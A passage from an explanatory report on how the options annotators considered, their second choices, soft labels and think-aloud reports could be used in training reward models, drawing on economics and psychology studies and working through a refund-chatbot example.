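Some of that agreement was also easy to get, because the model always counts the purchased brand as considered and the students presumably nearly always said they had considered what they bought. Under that assumption, the model identified only about four in ten of the brands that students said they had considered but didn't buy. A developer would be asking annotators about rejected options like these, since the label already records the chosen one.

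Van Nierop and colleagues also averaged the students' consideration slider with their acceptability slider, so the measure of stated consideration partly reflected preference. Liking a brand would raise both a student's answer and their chance of buying it. Stated consideration could therefore agree with consideration inferred from choices even if neither tracked what the student had weighed. The researchers took their results as strong support for inferring consideration from choices, but the results are weaker support for the accuracy of people's reports.

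If a model can partly infer from people's choices which options they considered, asking them may add little. Assele, Meulders and Vandebroek (2022) tested this with simulations in *The value of consideration data in a discrete choice experiment*. They built a model that uses people's stated consideration but allows for contradictions, as when someone picks an option they said they hadn't considered. It estimated average preferences barely better than a similar model that used only the choices. Modelling consideration helped when people shortlisted options by different criteria from those they used to choose, but this didn't require asking them what they had considered.

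This is the strongest evidence here against collecting stated consideration, but the simulations measured how well each model recovered a population's average preferences. Stated consideration may be more useful for learning what one person wants. The simulations were also of surveys, where the researcher knows every option offered, whereas an annotator may mention a reply that nobody showed them.

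Inaccurate reports can still be useful. *Joint Use of Attribute Importance Rankings and Non-attendance Data in Choice Experiments* examined a survey in Lebanon about safety certificates for food, in which people said which features of the products they had ignored. Their choices were inconsistent with those features having no value to them, so the reports were not literally true, but using the reports still improved the estimates of what people valued. A person who says they ignored the price may mean that it mattered less to them than other things, and a model that doesn't treat the answer as literally true can learn from it.

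### Asking for a second choice

Economists have had more success asking buyers what they would have bought if their choice had not been available. General Motors asked this in a 1993 survey of people who had just bought a new vehicle. *Differentiated Products Demand Systems from a Combination of Micro and Macro Data* (Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes, 2004) used 37,500 of the responses to study demand for 203 models of car, van and truck.

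A second choice can distinguish buyers who made the same purchase. Suppose two people buy the same cheap minivan. One would otherwise have bought a different minivan, and the other a cheap small car. This suggests that the first wanted a minivan and the second wanted a low price. Similarly, in the refund example, an annotator who picks partial credit could reveal whether they value generosity or policy by naming the reply they would have picked next.

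In the survey, second choices tended to resemble first choices. The correlation between the two was about 0.7 for price and about 0.6 for size. More than half of the Jeep Grand Cherokee buyers named the Ford Explorer as their second choice, while 166 buyers of the Ford Escort named over 50 different second choices.

When Berry and colleagues tried to estimate their full model from first choices alone, very different estimates of what buyers wanted fit the data about equally well. Adding the second choices showed which estimates were right. They also tried a simpler model, in which tastes depended only on recorded facts about a household, such as income and family size. It predicted that buyers of each of ten ordinary cars, from a tiny Geo Metro to a Lexus, would most often switch to a full-size Ford pickup.

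Berry and colleagues' full model correctly predicted the most common second choice for 9 of the 17 vehicles they examined closely, and its prediction was always among the top ten. Because they had fitted the model to the same survey, this shows it could reproduce the buyers' answers, but not that the buyers would have acted on them. They suggest that the answers may be more reliable than most survey responses because the buyers had just made an expensive purchase that took time and thought. Annotators usually have much less at stake.

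The second-choice question avoids some of the problems with stated consideration. Buyers don't have to remember what they were thinking, and the answer clearly means that they preferred this vehicle to every other except the one they bought.

Berry and colleagues could use second choices to work out which vehicles buyers would switch between, but not how strongly overall demand responds to price. The survey also didn't ask whether people would have bought a vehicle at all without their first choice. Similarly, an annotator's second choice could be a reply they would never want a chatbot to send. Economists are still developing the approach, and Conlon and Gortmaker (2023), in *Incorporating Micro Data into Differentiated Products Demand Estimation with PyBLP*, found that adding survey data on individual consumers can substantially improve demand estimates.

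### Which options come to mind

Unlike a car buyer looking through a list of models, an annotator writing a reply has to come up with the options. *To What Extent Memory Could Contribute to Impaired Food Valuation and Choices* compares this kind of decision to ordering a drink before seeing the menu. The diner can only order a drink they remember, and experiments have found that making some options easier to recall changes what people choose.

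Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), in *How we know what not to think*, reviewed research from across the cognitive sciences and concluded that people by default consider actions that are both likely and generally valuable. *Generating Options and Choosing Between Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value* supports this with nine experiments on 3,972 people in the United States. People used cached values, which are stored estimates of how good an option generally is, to think of options, and a different kind of evaluation to choose between them. An annotator who has handled many refund requests might therefore think of partial credit because it usually works, and miss a better answer to an unusual request.

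Carson and Louviere worried that people might forget or omit poor options when they answer a survey. But if poor options seldom come to mind in the first place, even a complete and accurate list will contain mostly good ones. A learner that treats this list as a fair sample of possible replies will underestimate how much the annotator cares about the qualities the listed replies share.

People don't always think of good options first. *People's thinking plans adapt to the problem they're trying to solve* (Ongchoco, Knobe and Jara-Ettinger, 2024) found that people prioritized low-value options when the problem made that worthwhile. The researchers suggest that this could help in delicate social situations, where people need to know what to avoid. An annotator replying to someone in distress might start with what not to say, and so list more bad replies than they would for a refund request.

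The same research includes one of the more direct checks on whether people can report what they thought about. Participants had five seconds to study six puzzle pieces, and had to rotate a piece in their heads to see whether it fitted. Larger pieces were worth more points if they fitted. Participants then clicked on the pieces they had thought about, choosing 2.7 on average and favouring the potentially valuable ones.

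Participants might have clicked on the pieces they felt they should have thought about, so the researchers ran a version that didn't ask for a report. After the five seconds, new participants had to say which of two pieces was better. They took an average of 2.6 seconds to compare two potentially valuable pieces and 5.2 seconds to compare two less valuable ones, which suggests that they had already worked out the answer for the valuable pair. When the pair was new to them, they were no longer faster with valuable pieces. They were faster again when smaller pieces were worth more, so they weren't just drawn to large shapes.

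The response times therefore support the reports, but only for groups. Different people took part in the two versions, so the results can't show whether any one person clicked on the right pieces. The conditions were also favourable, since participants answered immediately about a few pieces they had seen for five seconds. Edenbrandt and colleagues asked people to sum up 40 choices at the end of a session, and found much less agreement between reports and behaviour. Timing is a plausible reason, although the two studies differ in too many ways to show this. A developer can easily ask annotators about each reply as soon as they have judged it, but people who expect the question may start to judge differently, which is why Edenbrandt and colleagues waited.

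## How rejected options can be used to train a reward model

Suppose the annotator in the refund case picks partial credit over the refusal, then accurately reports that they also considered and rejected a full refund. A developer can add the full refund to the softmax formula as a third option, or record it as an extra comparison. The two methods change the reward model's scores by different amounts, and both can make the scores less accurate if the developer misunderstands why the annotator rejected the full refund.

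### The calculation with three options

Say that, partway through training, the reward model scores the partial credit (B) at 1, the full refund (C) at 0.5 and the refusal (A) at 0. If the choice set contains only A and B, the annotator's choice has a probability of e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 0.73. Adding C gives

P(B) = e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰·⁵ + e⁰) = 2.72 / (2.72 + 1.65 + 1) = 0.51.

C now has a probability of 0.31 and A has 0.19.

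Training raises the log probability of the annotator's choice, and the gradient with respect to each reply's score shows how strongly training pushes that score up or down. The gradient is 1 minus the reply's probability for the chosen reply, and the negative of the reply's probability for a rejected one. The label alone pushes B up by 0.27 and A down by 0.27, and has no direct effect on C. With the report included, training pushes B up by 0.49, A down by 0.19 and C down by 0.31. It pushes C down more than A because the reward model had scored C closer to B.

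If the developer instead records "B over C" as a second comparison alongside "B over A", the pushes from the two comparisons add up, so B goes up by 0.65, C down by 0.38 and A down by 0.27. These numbers are larger because the method counts one decision as two independent ones.

Developers face the same choice when annotators rank several replies. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) describes two ways to learn from a ranking of K replies. One splits the ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. The other uses the Plackett–Luce model, which treats the ranking as if the annotator picked the best reply, then the best of those left, and so on. Splitting keeps the data but discards the joint structure of the ranking, according to *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026).

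A developer might also assume that the full refund was the runner-up, giving the ranking B, C, A. Its probability under Plackett–Luce is 0.51 × 1.65 / (1.65 + 1) = 0.32. Training on this ranking pushes A's score down by 0.56 and C's up by 0.07, because C now ranks above A. So the remark "I also thought of a full refund" can lower or raise C's score, depending on how the developer records it. The annotator never said whether a full refund was better than a refusal, and with the three-option formula the developer doesn't have to assume either.

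As in the peanut example, the formula can allow for unreliable reports. If the developer thinks there is a 70% chance that the annotator really weighed the full refund, the probability of choosing B becomes 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 0.73 = 0.57. The downward push on C then shrinks from 0.31 to 0.19.

### Why the option lost

The three-option calculation is right if the annotator considered the full refund on its merits and preferred the credit. It needs changing if a rule excluded the refund, and it shouldn't be used for a reply the annotator never considered.

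The annotator rejected C, a full refund after the deadline, because "Policy doesn't allow it." This shop's chatbot shouldn't offer such refunds, so lowering C's score gives the right behaviour for now. But C differs from B both in breaking the policy and in giving the customer more money, so the reward model could learn to give generous responses lower scores. The low score will also be out of date if the shop later extends its deadline.

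A developer can avoid both problems by training one score for preferences and another for rule violations. The developer then uses the annotator's remark to mark C as a violation and leaves C out of the preference comparison, where the probability of choosing B remains 0.73. If the annotator adds that they would have given the full refund if policy allowed it, the developer can also record "C over B" as a preference while the rule still blocks C. DeepMind collected separate judgements like these. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that Glaese and colleagues asked annotators whether replies broke particular rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", and notes that this wording suggests annotators are detecting something objective. If so, a second person can check the answer more easily than they could check a preference.

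Treating an option the annotator never thought of as one they rejected does much more damage. Suppose 100 annotators write their own replies to the customer, and the developer sorts the replies into A, B, C and a fourth type, D, which offers an exchange for another product. Only ten annotators think of an exchange, and all ten offer it. The other 90 divide among A, B and C in the proportions calculated above, so about 17 refuse, 46 offer credit and 28 offer a full refund.

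A developer who assumes that all 100 considered an exchange will conclude that 90 of them rejected it. The best-fitting score for D is then ln(10/16.8) = −0.52, lower than the score for a flat refusal, even though everyone who thought of an exchange preferred it. Under the same assumption, if nobody had thought of an exchange, training would lower D's score without limit. If the developer instead includes D only for the ten who considered it, training on the same data raises D's score above that of every other reply.

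Guessing which alternatives people considered can lead a method to misjudge how much a demonstration reveals, according to *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which studies robots that teach people by demonstration. The method can overestimate this by including alternatives nobody had in mind, or underestimate it by leaving out alternatives people did consider.

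Dropping every unreported option isn't safe either. People tend to leave out the options they liked least, so dropping those options creates the selection bias that Carson and Louviere describe. In the exchange example, a narrower question is enough: "Did you think of offering an exchange?"

### Turning a sketch into a reply

A reward model scores complete replies, so someone has to turn a rejected option such as "a full refund" into a reply before it can be used for training. Annotators could write the reply, but that would take the time that developers save by collecting comparisons instead of demonstrations. A language model could write it cheaply, but might do it badly. If it writes a curt message granting the refund, and the developer enters that message as the loser in a comparison, the reward model may learn to give curt messages lower scores, even though the annotator rejected the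 refund and never saw the message.

Developers already use language models to write rejected replies. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that, for the part of Llama 3 that handles images, Meta had a model insert subtle errors into good answers and used the altered versions as rejected replies. However, the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) warns that reward models trained on such pairs often generalise poorly because they learn to recognise the pattern of the edits. For Seed1.5-VL, which also handles images, annotators ranked several of the model's replies and picked one that needed only light editing to correct or improve.

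A written-out reply offering a full refund would be less likely to carry such a pattern if one model wrote both B and C, at similar length and in a similar tone. The developer could then ask the annotator which of the two is better. This would produce an ordinary preference label on two real texts and reveal whether the annotator secretly favoured the refund. The developer would use the annotator's report only to decide which reply to generate. However, each reported option would then require a second judgement.

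### Showing annotators more replies

Instead of asking annotators to recall the alternatives they considered, developers can show them more replies to choose from. The rejected options are then complete texts. Current datasets take their rejected options from the replies shown to annotators, even when an expert writes the accepted one. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a dataset with 2,357 accepted and 5,329 rejected replies to 2,243 prompts. In 91% of its preference pairs, an expert wrote the accepted reply. The rejected replies came from several AI models, so the data don't include alternatives that the experts considered and discarded while writing.

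In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) tested whether larger sets of replies help. They generated several replies to each prompt, ranked them with an existing reward model, and used the rankings to train small chatbots. For training, they used variants of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on preferences without fitting a separate reward model. The table shows how often another AI model preferred the trained Llama 3 8B's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's on a standard test.

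| What the chatbot learned from | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of replies | 40.2% | 41.2% |
| The best reply in a larger set, with a softmax over the set | 48.1% | 41.3% |
| The best two replies in order, with a softmax at each step | 47.7% | 40.1% |
| The best two replies in order, split into pairs | 38.5% | 33.0% |

The big improvement that larger sets seem to give disappears once the scores are corrected for answer length. On a second test of technical problem-solving, choosing the best of a larger set raised the win rate from 32.6% to 35.6%. Splitting a ranking into pairs was more clearly harmful, since it lowered the win rate on every measure. For a developer adding reported options to a choice, the softmax is therefore probably better than extra comparisons, although DPO results may not carry over to reward models.

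Longer rankings also stopped helping. With a different choice model, which uses only the order of the replies, Tang and Feng got a win rate of 53.0% from the best two of five replies and 51.1% from the best four. The difference is only slightly larger than the standard error of either figure, but their explanation that lower-ranked replies are harder to tell apart is plausible.

Their rankings came from a reward model, and people are probably less consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, and favoured the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. Judgements of "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers left them out when testing models. Ranking nine replies requires many judgements between replies that are this close in quality.

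Showing annotators more of the chatbot's replies won't help if it never drafts one that offers a full refund. An annotator who mentions considering a full refund gives the developer a reply that sampling missed.

### Second choices with probabilities

Annotators can also say how close the decision was. If someone gives a 70% chance that B is better than A, the best fit scores B higher than A by ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. A label that only marks B as better would widen the gap each time it was used in training. The reward model in the refund example already has a gap of 1, so the 70% answer would narrow it slightly.

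In the best-known test of this idea, *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022), 248 people labelled small, blurry pictures with one of ten categories, such as "frog" or "truck". Participants gave the most probable category and its probability, could add a second choice with its own probability, and ticked any categories that the picture was definitely not. If someone answered "truck" at 70% and "automobile" at 20%, the researchers spread the remaining 10% over the categories that the person hadn't ruled out. They therefore treated unmentioned categories differently from rejected ones, a distinction that is important in the exchange example.

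Training on about six of these detailed labels per picture worked roughly as well as training on 51 ordinary ones. The researchers scored trained classifiers by how far their probabilities were from those in people's labels, so lower scores are better. Classifiers scored 1.37 with the detailed labels, 1.33 with the ordinary ones, and 2.03 when each picture had only its official category. When training used one person's label at a time instead of an average, they scored 1.28 with the detailed labels and 1.29 with the ordinary ones.

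But a detailed label took a median of 32 seconds and an ordinary one about 1.8, so six detailed labels took 192 seconds per picture, about twice as long as 51 ordinary ones. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit is unclear once total time is counted. Their method makes most sense where annotators are scarce, as in medicine, where doctors already report alternatives as part of their work. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) treats dermatologists' differential diagnoses (lists of conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms) as partial rankings and combines them into a plausibility for each condition.

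Second choices may be worth collecting even without probabilities. When Collins and colleagues kept only the two categories each person named and weighted them equally, the score was 1.30, compared with 1.28 for the full labels. They estimate that collecting only these two choices would take 77 seconds per picture instead of 192. The first choice matched the official category about 84% of the time, and one of the two matched it 92% of the time, so when the first choice was wrong, the second was right about half the time.

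These results may not transfer well to chatbot replies. Participants all chose from the same ten categories, whereas an annotator writing a reply has no such list. The researchers also asked participants to think about how 100 other people would answer, so the probabilities are partly predictions about others rather than reports of their own doubts.

### Inferring the options from choices

Developers could also infer annotators' consideration sets from their choices instead of asking about them, as van Nierop and colleagues did for laundry detergent. *Demand Estimation under Uncertain Consideration Sets* (Jagabathula, Mitrofanov and Vulcano, 2019) compared models that do this with standard models, which assume customers consider everything on offer. The models with hidden consideration sets predicted purchases better when the record of what was on offer was noisy and the noise differed between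 the fitting and test data, but they had no particular advantage otherwise.

A shop's records are noisy in this sense if they list a product as available when the shelf is empty. The problem is worse on online platforms, because customers usually consider only a small part of what is listed. The models with hidden sets did much better there.

Inferring which options an annotator considered should add little when the annotator compares two replies. It is more appealing when the annotator writes a reply, but also harder to do. In *Consider or Choose?*, Akchen and Mitrofanov (2023) studied an extreme model in which customers form a consideration set and then pick from it at random. They proved that, under this model, these sets can be inferred from how often people choose each product on different menus. Grocery shops sell the same coffees every week in varying combinations, but each chatbot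 prompt calls for new replies, so a developer would rarely see the same option on two menus.

On real grocery data, the random-pick model predicted purchases about as well as more advanced models that include preferences. This makes consideration look important, but it also suggests that we may not be able to tell from purchases alone whether shoppers disliked a product or never considered it. Annotators can at least try to explain why they didn't choose an option.

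### Tests of reported alternatives

No published experiment seems to have compared a reward model trained on the alternatives annotators said they considered with one trained on labels alone. The closest evidence comes from one experiment on language models and one study of car buyers.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had annotators compare pairs of long answers, mark the passages they liked or disliked, and tick reasons. The small Llama model that had written the answers then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time. Each new version was paired with the previous one for training, with the new version as the winner. Annotators here use their comments to indicate a reply they would have preferred, rather than one they rejected, and a model writes that reply.

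The researchers trained the chatbot directly on these pairs. Four people compared its answers with those of other versions, and the researchers converted their judgments into Elo ratings. The chatbot trained on rewrites scored 1634, and the one trained on ordinary comparisons scored 1465. This 169-point gap implies that the first would win about 73% of the time, but the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points. Marking passages increased the annotators' time per pair by only 9%, from 419 to 455 seconds.

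Part of the gain could come from the rewriting itself. The experiment didn't test having the model revise its answers without the annotators' comments, so we can't tell how much the comments contributed. No one checked whether each rewrite was an improvement, either. CH-Wang and colleagues concede that some intermediate versions may be worse than the originals, and report that training on the step-by-step edits with ordinary DPO sometimes failed badly.

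*Vehicle Choice Behavior and the Declining Market Share of U.S. Automakers* (Train and Winston, 2007), the study of car buyers, did use reported alternatives. It surveyed 458 people who had bought or leased a new vehicle and asked which others they had seriously considered. Most named one, and nobody named more than five. Train and Winston treated the purchase and the considered vehicles as a ranking and calculated its probability by multiplying softmax formulas, as in the Plackett–Luce calculation for B, C and A. Like the older method that Carson and Louviere describe, this ranks every considered option above every option that wasn't considered, which would be wrong for a reply that an annotator thought of and immediately dismissed.

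Train and Winston could detect statistically significant variation in buyers' tastes, beyond what their recorded characteristics explained, only when they included the vehicles buyers had considered. They then found it for several vehicle features. Berry and colleagues found the same when they used data on second choices.

The estimates for the rest of the model hardly changed, which fits the small benefit Assele and colleagues found in their simulations. If annotators resemble car buyers, reported alternatives may not improve the usual reward model much, since it learns one set of scores for everybody. They look more promising for reward models that learn each annotator's preferences, where a developer may have only a few labels per person.

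## Thinking aloud during a judgement, and whether it changes the judgement

An annotator who thinks aloud doesn't have to remember which options they weighed, because they say each thought as it comes. But if speaking changes which reply they pick, the developer gets a detailed account of a judgement that the annotator wouldn't otherwise have made. Psychologists measure this effect, called reactivity, by comparing people who report their thoughts with people who do the same task in silence.

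### Which thoughts people can speak

The main theory of thinking aloud comes from *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980). At the time, many psychologists dismissed people's accounts of their own thinking as unscientific. Ericsson and Simon pointed out that the same psychologists trusted participants' spoken answers to problems. They proposed treating spoken thoughts as behaviour that a theory of thinking has to explain, like eye movements or response times, without assuming that people describe their own minds correctly.

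In their theory, short-term memory holds the few items a person is attending to, perhaps four at a time. Long-term memory holds far more, but people can report only the thoughts that pass through short-term memory. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head might think of 315 (7 × 45) on the way to 765, and could say so. Someone adding 3 and 4 just remembers that the answer is 7, so they have no steps to report.

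Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalisation. At Level 1, the thought is already in words and the person says it. At Level 2, they have to put it into words first, as when they describe a mental picture. At Level 3, they do something more with the thought, such as explaining it or checking whether it is the kind the researcher wants. Drivers who must announce every hazard they see are at Level 3, because they have to keep deciding what counts as a hazard.

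The theory predicts that Level 1 has no effect on performance and that Level 2 only slows people down. Level 3 can change what people do, because it makes them consider information they would otherwise ignore. An annotator who says "B at least offers something concrete" as they think it is at Level 1 or 2. If the annotator has to justify every choice, they may start looking for features that are easy to justify.

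The same request can affect one annotator's judgement and not another's. Ericsson and Simon expect little effect when a researcher asks for information the person would have had in mind anyway. Asking for reasons should hardly affect an annotator who already checks each reply against the shop's policy, but it could affect one who goes by an overall impression.

Most of the reviewed experiments fit the theory. In one, 40 people thought aloud while working out which feature distinguished pairs of letters, and 20 worked in silence. The two groups did equally well, but the group thinking aloud took about 50% longer. Explaining had larger effects. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of discs between pegs, people who had to give a reason for every move needed fewer moves and later did better on a harder version. A follow-up found a similar reduction in moves when people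 gave their reasons silently, so the improvement seems to come from finding a reason, even if it isn't spoken.

### Collecting and coding spoken thoughts

In a typical think-aloud study, the researcher asks participants to say whatever they are thinking, without explaining it, and lets them practise on an unrelated task. In *The validity of verbal protocols* (Russo, Johnson and Stephens, 1989), 24 students spent a two-hour session practising different kinds of report on a number puzzle. In later sessions, if a student fell silent for more than a few seconds, the researcher said, "Please tell me what you are thinking." This happened about once every 50 problems.

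Researchers then transcribe the recordings, split them into statements and sort the statements into categories. Russo and colleagues separated remarks about what a student saw from early inferences, late inferences and strategies. The students made about 10 statements while solving a sum and about 18 while solving a visual puzzle. In the refund example, a coder could mark "Could we give the money back?" as an option considered and "that's against policy" as the reason for rejecting it.

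Transcribing and coding recordings by hand takes so long that most studies have been small. Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, automated both steps. They recorded 640 people playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Software transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a map of the combinations the player had tried. The maps agreed moderately well with those of human coders. Such a map is close to a record of someone's consideration set, including abandoned options. But a remark such as "maybe something warmer" is harder to map than a combination of numbers, because it could refer to many possible replies.

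What researchers ask also affects how much they can trust the answer. Ericsson and Simon rank three kinds of evidence that someone used a particular subgoal in solving a problem. The strongest is the person mentioning it unprompted. It is weaker if they name it when asked whether they had any subgoals, and weakest if they say yes when asked about that subgoal by name, since they could say yes without remembering anything. By the same logic, if an annotator answers yes to "Did you think of offering an exchange?", that is weaker evidence that they considered it than an unprompted "we could swap it for another one".

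Thinking aloud also misses thoughts that pass too quickly. Recognising something familiar can take as little as 50 to 100 milliseconds, and Ericsson and Simon argue that its intermediate steps never enter short-term memory. With practice, people also stop attending to the steps of a task, so an annotator who has judged a thousand refund replies may see at once that A is worse and have little to say about why. People also stop talking when a task gets difficult, which may be when a developer most wants to hear from them.

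An annotator who doesn't mention an option, such as a full refund, may still have considered it and dismissed it too quickly to say so. Silence is therefore weak evidence that they never considered the option, but if they do mention it, the developer has good grounds for recording that they considered it.

### Whether thinking aloud changes performance

Russo and colleagues tested the theory on four tasks. In the gambles task, students had to choose the bet with the higher expected payoff, for example between a 32% chance of $6.90 (worth $2.21 on average) and a 54% chance of $4.30 (worth $2.32). The theory predicts that thinking aloud won't affect accuracy on this task or on anagrams, because people already hold the information for both in words or numbers. The prediction was less certain for mental addition, because students had to keep partial sums in mind while talking, and for visual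 puzzles known as Raven's matrices, because students had to translate patterns into words.

| Task | Predicted change in accuracy | Measured change in accuracy | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between gambles | None | +20 percentage points | +22% |
| Anagrams | None | Not significant | +44% |
| Adding three three-digit numbers | Possible | −14 percentage points | +7%, not significant |
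| Raven's matrices | Possible | Not significant | +7%, not significant |

The improvement on the gambles contradicts the theory. Russo and colleagues suggest that students tried harder because someone was listening. The arithmetic was tedious, and a student working in silence could guess without anyone noticing. Annotators who know that their employer will hear their reasoning might also try harder. The developer would then be measuring the effect of supervision as well as the effect of thinking aloud.

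The experiment is weaker than its number of trials suggests. Each accuracy figure comes from 270 problems but only six students, and the six who thought aloud on a task were different from the six who did it in silence. Russo and colleagues allowed for differences between students in their analysis, but a few unusually good or bad students could still have had a large effect on the results.

A much larger body of evidence supports Ericsson and Simon. In *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?*, Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined 94 comparisons, with nearly 3,500 participants, between people who reported their thoughts during a task and people who did it in silence. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than those who worked in silence.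 Thinking aloud, describing and explaining all tended to make people slower.

Thinking aloud can change accuracy on particular tasks even when its average effect is zero. Russo and colleagues also found no significant effect on accuracy when they averaged over their four tasks, because the gain on the gambles offset the loss on the sums. The effect may also depend on who is speaking. The students' accuracy on Raven's matrices hardly changed, but Fox and Charness found in *How to gain eleven IQ points in ten minutes* (2010) that thinking aloud improved older adults' scores on the same kind of puzzle. Other researchers have found that it can make people worse at recognising faces and at solving puzzles that depend on a sudden insight.

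Russo and colleagues therefore recommend checking for reactivity in each new task by including a silent group. A developer could easily do this by randomly assigning some annotators to judge the same pairs without speaking. If 60% of the silent annotators pick B over A, the developer would need about 350 independent labels from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70% among those who think aloud. If the groups differ, the comparison can't show which one is right, because a preference between two polite replies has no correct answer.

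### Explaining a preference

The best-known evidence that giving reasons can harm a judgement comes from Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), in which 49 students rated brands of strawberry jam that experts had also rated. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, each student tasted five jams. Half then wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. The ratings of the students who analysed their reasons had a correlation of 0.11 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.55 for the other group.

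Wilson and Schooler argue that people asked for reasons focus on what they can put into words and then base their preference on it. A taster who can describe a jam as chunky may start to care about chunkiness, even if it had little to do with their first reaction. This is reactivity at Level 3, so it is consistent with Ericsson and Simon's theory. An annotator could make the same mistake by preferring the reply with more bullet points because that preference is easier to justify than one based on tone.

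In a second experiment, 243 students chose between university courses. As in the first, analysing their reasons made their choices less like those experts recommended. Rating every feature of every course had the same effect, and seems to have made the courses look more alike. Developers make a similar request when they ask annotators to score each reply for accuracy, tone and length before choosing a winner, but nobody knows whether this affects preference labels in the same way.

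The jam experiment has several weaknesses. According to the MIT Press Reader, most students tasted all five jams before writing about any of them, so they may have struggled to remember each taste. In an early version, five students gave their reasons straight after each jam, and their ratings agreed better with the experts', though five people are too few to establish much. The students who gave reasons also rated the jams in line with those reasons, perhaps because they thought the researchers would check for consistency. Each group had only about 25 students. The course experiment supports the general finding, but it comes from the same researchers, and independent repetitions of the jam tasting are hard to find.

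Disagreeing with experts isn't necessarily a mistake when the question is what someone likes. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that people who think about their reasons might end up with better-informed preferences. They tested this by letting students choose a poster to take home. Students who had analysed their reasons tended to pick a different kind of poster from those who hadn't, and were less satisfied with it three weeks later. This is more worrying for a developer than the jam result, because the choices were judged by the students' own later opinions.

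Giving reasons improved people's performance on the Tower of Hanoi but made them worse at rating jam. A plausible explanation is that people can say why a move in the puzzle is good, but find it hard to describe much of what makes a jam pleasant. Judging chatbot replies involves both kinds of quality. An annotator can quote the policy that a reply breaks, but may struggle to say why an apology sounds insincere. Asking for reasons could therefore make labels more accurate about policy and less accurate about tone.

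### Requiring reasons to improve the labels

Some researchers use reactivity deliberately. They require reasons, hoping that annotators will judge more carefully. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, tested this on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Workers judged whether web pages were relevant to a search, such as one for dogs to adopt. In one version of the job, workers also had to paste two or three sentences from the page that supported their answer. The researchers chose quotations over free-text reasons partly because a program can check that a quotation appears on the page.

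Each version collected five judgements on each of 700 pages, and the researchers compared these judgements with existing labels from trained assessors. Since 54% of the pages were relevant, a worker who always answered "relevant" would have been right 54% of the time.

| Who judged each page | Accuracy without a quotation | Accuracy with a quotation |
|---|---|---|
| One worker | 65% | 80% |
| Five workers, answers combined | 86% | 92% |

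The researchers calculated these figures without using the quotations. The gain came from requiring workers to quote the page, so a developer could get it without reading the reasons or training a model on them. Three workers who had to quote the page were also more accurate than five who didn't.

Agreement between workers rose from 0.61 to 0.79, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. These values look too high given the accuracy figures. If single workers were right 80% of the time and simple majorities of five were right 92% of the time, agreement could not exceed about 0.64. The accuracy figures are probably more reliable, since a later analysis of part of the same data found a similar gain in accuracy.

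Supplying a quotation took little extra time once workers were used to it. Those who completed at least 20 jobs eventually averaged 29 seconds with a quotation and 27 seconds without. Careful workers may find a supporting passage anyway. But in earlier research on film reviews, marking the passages that supported a label doubled the time annotators took.

McDonnell and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gain. Looking for a quotation may make people read more carefully, and it makes cheating less attractive, because finding a plausible quotation for a random answer takes about as much effort as doing the job properly. The experiment can't separate these explanations. If deterring cheats accounts for most of the gain, the requirement would do less to improve the work of annotators who are already careful. It may deter fewer cheats now than it did in 2016, since a worker can have a chatbot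 produce both an answer and a matching quotation.

The requirement may also have changed who did the work. Workers on Mechanical Turk choose their jobs, and both versions paid five cents, so people looking for quick money may have avoided the one that asked for more work. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) checked part of this explanation in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, using the 43% of the data they still had. Accuracy rose from 61.5% to 74.7% among inexperienced workers and from 63% to 78.5% among experienced ones, so a difference in experience can't explain the gain. But experienced workers can be careless too, and Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge that equal pay may have affected the comparison in other ways.

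The quotations also helped people who did read them. When a second worker reviewed the first worker's answer and quotation, accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. The researchers didn't test a reviewer who saw only the answer, so part of this improvement may come from the second opinion.

They also tried discarding judgements whose quotations didn't resemble anyone else's, which raised the accuracy of five workers from 92% to 96%. But when Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) collected about 25,000 judgements for a larger study, *Crowd vs. Expert*, the same kind of filtering lowered accuracy. There is therefore better evidence for requiring quotations than for analysing them.

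Whether a page is relevant to a search is a fairly objective question, and workers could point to the answer on the page. Preferences between chatbot replies are less objective, so the gain may be smaller for them, and the jam experiment suggests that giving reasons could make judgements of taste worse. The value of asking for reasons also depends on which judgement the developer wants. People who use a chatbot seldom stop to justify their reactions, so labels from annotators who do may be a poor guide to what users will like. For a reply about tax or medicine, though, a developer might reasonably prefer the more careful judgement even if most users would react differently.

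### Recording how annotators read

Developers can also learn about a judgement without asking the annotator to put anything into words. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) introduces PreferRead, a dataset of how people read pairs of chatbot replies before choosing one. The text is blurred, and annotators reveal it a little at a time by moving the mouse over it. Their mouse movements show roughly which words they read, in what order and for how long, without the special equipment that eye tracking needs.

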